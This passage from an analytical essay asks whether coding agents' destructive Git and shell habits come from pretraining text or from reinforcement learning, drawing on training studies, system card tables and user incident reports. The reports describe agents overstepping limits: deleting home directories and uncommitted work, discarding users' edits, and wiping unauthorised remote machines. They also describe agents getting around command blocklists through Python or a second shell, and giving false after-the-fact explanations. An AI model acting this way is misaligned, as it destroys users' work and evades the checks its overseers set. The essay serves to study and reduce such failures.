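All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The benefit therefore persisted after this further training, although the added documents lowered scores on general benchmarks by 2–4 percentage points. However, the team trained each version only once, used multiple-choice questions and did not apply RL with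 automatically checked answers, the stage that matters most for a coding agent.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, fills part of that gap, and its design is the closest of these to the Git experiment. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and the third on no extra documents. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without safety training.

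On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more varied chat tests, the version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. In tests of agents, which included impossible programming tasks that can lead a model to cheat, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. These results resemble the second row of the table of possible outcomes, where the effects of differences in the text disappear during RL. OpenAI calls the work preliminary, and stories about fictional AIs are less closely related to terminal use than a revised Git recipe would be.

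Baines and colleagues tested how easily later training overrides added text. Their models assigned crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fair rules or by the lowest price. They trained the main model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the lowest price reduced this to 13%, although the model described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

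Training in a disposable container resembles those ambiguous examples, because careful and careless agents can earn the same reward there. A few tasks in which skipping a check saves time or passes more tests could have the same effect as the 164 examples. This is an analogy, because choosing a crew doesn't involve running commands.

RL also weakened the effect when the training tasks were ambiguous. When another model answered without reasoning first, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 points with RL. When that model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew. Similarly, in the test by Ding and colleagues, ChatGLM-4.6 suggested backups and then ran the forbidden hard reset.

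Kutasov and colleagues had a more encouraging result. The models they had first trained on documents and stories about good behaviour kept their advantage throughout RL. But their RL tasks rewarded harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. Whether the effect of added text lasts may depend largely on whether later training reinforces the same behaviour.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens explaining the intended rules before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. This worked better than fine-tuning alone at every scale tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The equivalent for Git would be to train a model on recipes that explain the checks, then on agent tasks that reward running them.

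### Why rewriting is the better remedy

Removing destructive commands from the corpus could make an agent worse at using them for ordinary work, such as deleting stale build folders, and at recognising them in other people's code. For example, if a colleague's `cleanup.sh` ends with `git clean -fdx`, an agent reviewing the script should point out that it will delete the `.env` file of every developer who runs it.

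Removing only the recommendations that lack warnings would do less damage, but it would still leave agents other ways to delete things. An agent that rarely uses `rm -rf` can call Python's `shutil.rmtree`, which deletes a folder just as thoroughly. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) similarly reports that models generalised unsafe behaviour from safe training data. Neither filtering nor rewriting alone prevented this, but adding regular reflections on safety throughout the pretraining text did. The equivalent for Git might be a habit of asking what a command will destroy, whichever tool the agent uses.

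Rewriting keeps the command and adds the missing condition, but the form of the new text matters. When Baines and colleagues replaced demonstrations of some charter rules with descriptions of them, the model followed those rules less well. A model should therefore learn more from two terminal sessions with different `git status` outputs than from a paragraph advising caution. Baines and colleagues also cite research in which models failed to learn negations properly, so "run `git status` first" may be a safer lesson than "never run `git reset --hard` with unsaved edits", which still places the command beside the situation where it does harm.

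The developer must also decide when to add the new text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, kept the data sources the same and started their safety measures after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training tokens. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20–60% often made models most robust to later fine-tuning on harmless data. Tice and colleagues found that documents added only in the final 1% of base-model training had nearly as much effect after post-training as documents added throughout. A developer could therefore test rewritten recipes on an existing base model with little extra training. Removing the original pages can't be tested this way, because the model has already learned from them.

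The amount of text is manageable. If a corpus contained 450,000 recommendations of a hard reset and each rewritten version took 500 tokens, the total would be 225 million tokens, less than OpenAI used in its March experiment. The quality of the rewrites is a larger problem. A model that rewrites freeCodeCamp's recipe might add a stash but omit `--include-untracked`, and repeat the original mistake hundreds of thousands of times. Developers could catch this by running each new recipe in a test repository with an unsaved edit, an untracked file and an unpushed commit, and checking that all three survive.

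Habits learned from better text would still have to last through RL. Baines and colleagues also invented a dialect of Python and trained models on documents describing its rules. They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of only half of these rules, and the models followed the other half less often than before. An agent that learned to check for unsaved work from the rewritten recipes could likewise lose the habit if no later training task gives it a reason to check.

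### OpenAI's pretraining changes and GPT-6 Astra

In its August 2026 incident report, OpenAI said it was expanding the safety material in pretraining. One part covers safety reasoning for agents, including "the risks of destructive actions" and unauthorised access. Another covers the model's values and the limits on its behaviour in a wider range of settings. The company was also strengthening its filters for synthetic data that could introduce or reinforce misaligned behaviour. Stronger filters might help stop one model's destructive habits from being passed on to the next.

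The measures both add and filter text, but OpenAI gave no amounts or examples and did not mention Git. It also planned changes to RL, such as wider use of reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour and more training against agents' harmful actions. Many of the methods were in development before the July incident that prompted the report.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model's alignment improvements ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in RL. The company doesn't say whether the new data included the material on destructive actions.

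OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing, project management and other applications. The tasks had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. One set of results includes a confirmation policy, which gives the model instructions on when to ask the user before acting.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
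|---|---|---|
| Destructive action, without the policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any misaligned outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, Astra did much better than the other model. Neither model took a destructive action when given the policy, so instructions alone were enough to remove the difference in these tests.

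OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks, with a model simulating the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. This category includes deleting cloud data without permission, disabling monitoring and uploading private code. The four Astra cases that OpenAI describes involve credentials, permissions and safeguards rather than deleted files, so the fall from 73 to 34 doesn't measure how often either model destroys a user's work.

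Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being evaluated in 9.6% of the Codex tasks, and Sol's did in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it recognised the test, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The improvement seems real, but its cause is unclear. Separating the effects of the new text and the new grading would take four models, and OpenAI has published results for two. The table shows those two models' overall rates without the confirmation policy.

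| | Old RL grading | New RL grading |
|---|---|---|
| Old pretraining text | 18.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | No published result |
| New pretraining text | No published result | 3.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The odds of a misaligned outcome fell by a factor of about 6.6. The new text or the new grading could account for the whole drop, or each could have reduced the odds by a factor of about 2.6. The text might also have helped only because the new grading rewarded the behavior it taught. Even four models, one for each combination of old or new text and old or new grading, could separate these effects only if they were otherwise identical, and Astra is also more capable than Sol.

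RL alone is a plausible explanation. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL in realistic scenarios to reward beneficial traits. Behaviour improved across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training scenarios didn't cover. OpenAI could test how much the text contributed by training the two missing combinations at a smaller scale, much as it did with the three versions of its o4-mini-sized model in March.

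## What recorded deletions show about their origin

Nobody has published the retraining experiment for Git advice, but there are many records of agents deleting things. Some are in developers' system cards, and several hundred are complaints from users. They usually include the command and the damage, seldom the whole session, and never what the base model would have done in the same folder. They can therefore make one explanation, whether an inherited habit, a reinforced habit or a slip, more plausible in a particular case, but they can't establish which is correct.

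### Two collections of complaints

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security vulnerabilities. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Anthropic's Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

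They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused visible harm. Deletion accounted for 39% of the incidents and attacks, and unwanted writing, such as replacing a source file with a stub, accounted for 44%.

The model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, and in 130 of those it took a wrong action. Zhong and colleagues divide the wrong actions into pursuing the wrong goal (76 reports), going beyond the task (50) and using a tool incorrectly (27), with some overlap. The 27 reports of incorrect tool use come closest to slips. In one of them, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive. But these labels describe what went wrong in the session, so an agent that learned to reset folders from forum answers would get the same label as one that learned to do it because RL rewarded resets.

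*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) draws on 16,586 GitHub issues from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. A vote among three language models narrowed these to 789 possible safety failures, of which human readers confirmed 547. Destructive operations appeared in 134 of the confirmed issues, second only to violations of the user's instructions (221). An issue could have several labels. In two trial sets of 30 and 39 issues, the annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead author.

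One of the causes the annotators assigned, "reward exploitation", sounds like a reinforced habit. They applied it to 122 issues in which an agent made an error disappear without fixing it, for example by commenting out the broken code. However, they inferred this cause from the complaints and could not see what the model had been rewarded for in training.

More than 65% of the 547 failures happened during bug fixing or setup. This is consistent with agents inheriting the habit from developers' writing, since developers recommend `git clean -fdx` and `rm -rf node_modules` to one another for these tasks. RL could also have reinforced the habit, because RL for coding agents consists largely of repairing broken software. If people ask agents to fix bugs more often than anything else, the figure favors neither explanation.

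### Codex and the user's edits

The best-documented habit is one OpenAI found in its Codex models, which were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the session. Users had noticed it too. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, one complains that Codex restores files to the previous commit as "clean up" whenever a person changes them while it is working. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Codex with GPT-5.2 used `git restore` to discard a user's unrelated edits so that a pull request would be "clean".

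The same model behaved similarly in Cursor, another company's code editor. In the Cursor forum thread *Agent trying to do git diff/git status*, a user of GPT-5.2 asked that the agent stop assuming it had accidentally made edits that weren't its own. Cursor's staff replied that they had not seen this before. One complaint is weak evidence, but it suggests that the habit came partly from the model and not only from Codex's instructions.

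That user's diagnosis matches what an agent would learn in a clean container, where every edit is its own. Forum advice explains the behaviour less well. The pages on forcing a pull are written for people who know which edits are theirs, and they don't cover a second person changing files in the same folder at the same time.

Public text may still have supplied part of the habit. Developers often tell one another to keep unrelated changes out of a pull request. A person does this by staging only the relevant files, for example with `git add login.py`, and leaving the others alone. The agent in the GPT-5.2 report had the same aim but discarded the changes in the other files. RL in clean containers is the more likely source of the discarding, but this is a judgement about plausibility, because we don't know how often the base model does the same thing.

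To address this, OpenAI added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.3-Codex and rewarded the model for leaving that user's edits alone. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for GPT-5.3-Codex and three other models. The first column measures whether a model avoids accidental destructive actions and keeps the user's changes. The other two columns come from harder tests, in which the agent has to undo its own work after a long session in a folder that also contains the user's work.

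| Model (higher scores are better) | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own work perfectly | Kept the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The failure rate in the first column halved between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, from 24% to 12%. The simulated user may not explain the whole drop, because at the same time OpenAI added instructions to the Codex command-line tool telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before going on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had used extra prompting of this kind in both its earlier evaluations and the released product.

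GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor on the harder tests. Its score for preserving the user's work fell to 0.08, whereas a model that had learned never to revert anything would have preserved that work but failed to undo its own. GPT-5.3-Codex apparently still reverted files when the task called for it, and erased the user's edits in the process. It had learned to leave edits alone during ordinary tasks, but this did not carry over to tasks about undoing changes. OpenAI gives no sample sizes or exact definitions for these scores, so the fall from 0.09 to 0.01 could be partly noise.

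OpenAI then trained its agents to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting a simulated user's work. GPT-5.5 reverted its changes perfectly 52% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it preserved the user's work only slightly more often. The big improvement in preservation had come one model earlier, and OpenAI doesn't explain it in the card. GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in about 43% of these deliberately difficult tests.

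RL acts on the current probability of an action, whatever produced it, so the fact that OpenAI could reduce a habit with RL does not show that the habit came from RL. Suppose one model inherited a 24% rate of overwriting edits from pretraining, while another started at 3% and reached 24% during RL. Further training that lowers the log-odds by 0.84 would bring both models down to 12%, despite the habit's different origins.

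The success of the simulated user suggests that the earlier containers failed to teach the model something it needed to learn. That gap could have allowed RL to create the habit, or it could have left an inherited habit uncorrected. OpenAI would have to run the same test on the base model and on checkpoints from before it introduced the simulated user to tell which, and it has published neither result.

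### Deleted home directories

In July 2026, some GPT-5.6 users reported that Codex had unexpectedly deleted their files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, whom the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted on July 16, said the company had investigated "a handful of reports". Most commonly, he said, the user had given Codex full access to the computer, with the sandbox and automatic review both off. The model tried to change `$HOME` to point to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

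`HOME` is a variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, where programs look for their settings. Redefining it is a normal precaution in testing because it stops the program under test from reading or changing the developer's own configuration. Git's test suite, for example, points `HOME` at a scratch folder called the trash directory and deletes that folder when the tests finish. A model could learn this pattern from public code, but finding out how common it is in test scripts would take a corpus search, perhaps for test files that assign a new value to `HOME` and later contain an `rm -rf`.

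Git's scripts delete the scratch folder through a separate variable, `$TRASH_DIRECTORY`. A script that runs `rm -rf "$HOME"` instead depends on the override still being in force. There are at least two easy ways to get this wrong:

- In `HOME=/tmp/test rm -rf "$HOME"`, the shell fills in `$HOME` before it applies the new value, so the command deletes the real home directory.
- Some harnesses start a new shell for every command. If the agent overrides `HOME` in one command and cleans up in the next, the variable has its old value again.

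Sottiaux doesn't say in the explanation whether either of these happened. The guard against an empty variable, `${HOME:?}`, would not help in either case, because `HOME` is not empty but contains the wrong path.

OpenAI calls the deletions an honest mistake, and the available record supports that. Deleting a temporary directory after use is good practice, but the agent got the target wrong. Still, this error could do damage only because the agent cleaned up with a recursive deletion. The case may therefore combine a harmless habit, which the model could have learned from test scripts, with an error in shell programming.

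RL could have left that error uncorrected. If the training containers keep the project in `/work/repo`, an agent that deletes its home directory may still pass the tests, because they need little or nothing from that directory. If the project is inside the home directory, the same mistake deletes the project and the attempt scores zero. OpenAI hasn't described how its containers are laid out, but it could search saved rollouts for deleted home directories and check what those attempts scored.

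Agents from other developers had made similar mistakes before. In the collection by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Code tried to delete a file named `~`, which the shell treats as shorthand for the home directory unless the name is in quotation marks. Cursor, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, added the home directory as an extra argument to an `rm -rf` command and wiped the user's desktop. In another report, where the harness was at least partly at fault, Claude Code's shell lost track of its current folder after the user interrupted it, so an `rm -rf *` meant for a build folder ran at the top of the project.

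These agents made different mistakes, but each used `rm -rf`. Shared public text could explain that choice, but `rm -rf` is also the ordinary way to delete a folder on these systems, so an agent with no bad habits would use it too. The reports are better evidence that agents make mistakes with paths than that forum advice makes them reckless.

#### What the system card had warned about

In the GPT-5.6 card, published on July 9, a week before Willison's post, OpenAI warned that the models had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the absolute rates were low. OpenAI had replayed its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, and found that it took actions a reasonable user would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI listed carelessness with destructive actions as one form this could take, and advised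 users to supervise the agent during long tasks.

In one of the card's examples, a user authorised the deletion of three named remote virtual machines. When GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find machines with those names in one location, it chose three others without asking, killed their running processes and force-removed working folders. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might have been lost.

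The agent targeted these machines deliberately, not through a shell error, and had no permission to touch them. OpenAI suspects that such behaviour comes partly from the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which makes it a better candidate for a reinforced habit than the `$HOME` deletions. RL rewards agents for finding another way when the first attempt fails, and substituting a different machine is one such way. But OpenAI doesn't report which training tasks increased this persistence.

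The card also discloses that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting users' data without the extra cautious prompting that earlier models received. On the overwriting test, Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 for avoidance alone and equal to it when the score also required finishing the task. Removing the prompts could have made the model less careful in general, but a prompt about respecting users' edits would not obviously prevent a mistake about when the shell expands a variable.

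The model's reasoning could help distinguish a slip from a deliberate deletion. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol describes planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 does, which makes destructive behaviour easier for a monitor to spot. Reasoning that mentions only a temporary folder, followed by a command that removes the home directory, is strong evidence of a slip. OpenAI hasn't published the reasoning from the July cases.

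In an August report on a security incident, OpenAI announced changes to training, including pretraining material on destructive actions. These changes don't show why the home directories were deleted. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, took no destructive actions in OpenAI's simulated workplaces, but those tests don't show whether it still makes this mistake.

### Git commands that resemble forum advice

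The deletion that looks most like forum advice is reported in *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, on Cursor's forum. The user asked Cursor, which was running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for the right syntax to help a colleague with a Git problem. The agent supplied a `git fetch` command, then ran `git reset --hard origin/main` in the user's own project and destroyed hours of work.

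Fetching and then resetting to `origin/main` is freeCodeCamp's main recipe for forcing a pull. The request was also effectively a forum question, since one person was asking for a command on another's behalf. If a model has learned how people answer such questions, it would probably write these commands.

Forum text does not explain why the agent ran the second command. A Stack Overflow answer gives a command that the reader must choose to run, and this user had asked only for syntax. The agent more likely ran the command because of later training, in which the model learned to act on problems, or because of the harness. Cursor's auto-run setting was on, so nothing stopped the command. The user also recalled once telling Cursor not to run destructive commands, in a settings box that had since disappeared. Forum text and later training could both have contributed, but the post doesn't include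 the exact question or the full session, which might help distinguish their effects.

None of the five Git reports in the next table, all from the collection by Zhong and colleagues, fits quite as neatly.

| What the agent did | Closest advice on the web | How the situation differed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code ran `git reset --hard origin/main` while several copies of it were in use, destroying two days of uncommitted work | Forcing a pull | The folder held work that the reset was not meant to discard |
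| Claude Code ran `git reset --hard` without checking for staged or untracked files, and three files were lost | Undoing commits | A human reader would probably have known about the files |
| Gemini CLI ran `git clean` and `git reset --hard` on its own initiative, deleting 11.5 hours of work | Forcing a pull or repairing a build | The user had not decided to discard anything |
| Claude Code rebased a branch and force-pushed it | Pushing after a rebase | The branch belonged to another contributor |
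| Claude Code ran `git stash drop` against a written rule, deleting three days of work | Tidying up after restoring a stash | The stash still held work the user needed |

The first four deletions use the same commands as the web advice but break one of the conditions that advice depends on. This is consistent with an agent that learned the commands from the web and can't tell whose work is in the folder. It is also consistent with a habit learned in disposable containers, where those conditions nearly always hold.

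`git stash drop` differs from the other commands because guides to forcing a pull present the stash as the safe option. But developers routinely use it when restoring a stash causes a merge conflict, since Git then keeps the stash and they have to drop it by hand. The loss may also have been less final than the report suggests. Git stores a stash as a commit, so `git fsck` can often find it for a couple of weeks after it is dropped.

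The wording of these commands reveals little about their origin, because `git reset --hard origin/main` is the obvious way to write that operation. The flag used for the force-push would be more useful, since older answers use `--force` and GitLab's newer guide uses `--force-with-lease`, but the one-line summary omits it. The summary of another report, about Gemini CLI, names `git reset --force`. `git reset` has no `--force` option, so the agent, the user or whoever wrote the summary got the command wrong. Comparing spellings with a corpus therefore requires the original terminal log.

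Two reports of agents getting around blocked commands are more revealing, because reciting a popular command doesn't explain what the agents did. In one, Codex's built-in blocklist stopped `rm` and `git reset`, so the agent used Python's file-deletion library and its own editing tool instead. In the other, the open-source agent OpenCode ran a forbidden `git reset` by wrapping it in a second shell. The agents seem to have been pursuing a result, such as a clean folder, and to have looked for another method when the usual one failed. RL encourages that kind of persistence, but public text also contains many workarounds, and the first choice of command could still have come from a forum.

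Agents sometimes explain their own deletions, but these explanations are poor evidence about training. After dropping the stash, Claude Code wrote that it focuses on solving the problem and skips the step of checking the rules. That is consistent with a reinforced habit, but the explanation is itself generated text, produced after the user complained. In another report, Claude Code ran `git reset --hard` twice on startup and then cited a safety mechanism that had never existed.

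A model can also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context, regardless of where its habits came from. In 28 of the 290 reports, the user's instructions had dropped out of context, typically because the harness had condensed a long session.

### Why reports do not give rates

People rarely post on a forum when an agent runs `git reset --hard` and nothing is lost. Public reports therefore show some of the harm but not how often agents use the command. In the following invented example, one in five users who lose work reports it.

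| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard resets in a month | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that destroy someone's work | 1% | 5% |
| Losses | 100 | 50 |
| Public reports | 20 | 10 |

Agent A has twice as many reports as Agent B, but each reset by Agent B is five times as likely to destroy something, so ranking them by number of reports would wrongly make Agent A look more dangerous. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex don't show which is more dangerous. Al Hasan and Biswas say their own cases are concentrated in a few tools because those tools are popular and have busy issue trackers, and they caution that their data can't give the probability of failure for any type of task.

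Permissions also affect which deletions get reported. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the user had let the agent act without approval. An agent with the same habit in a stricter harness would ask first, the user would refuse, and probably nobody would file a report. Most of the known `$HOME` deletions happened to people who had turned off Codex's protections. The handful of reports about GPT-5.6 don't rule out that GPT-5.5 made the same mistake about as often inside a sandbox, where it could not reach the home directory.

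Users often leave out the prompt too, for privacy or because the project is confidential. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the user asked for a clean folder, an answer to a question or something unrelated. The tests for an inherited habit also need the prompt, because they give different checkpoints the same request in the same folder.

The reports also don't consistently record which version of a model was running. In the data from Al Hasan and Biswas, the number of failure labels roughly doubled between June and July 2025, from 47 to 100, and stayed at about that level or higher for the rest of the period. More people may have started using agents, a new model may have behaved worse, or users may have become more willing to complain. To look for a reinforced habit, a researcher would want to compare the months before and after a change in training, but most of these reports can't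 be identified as coming from before or after the change.
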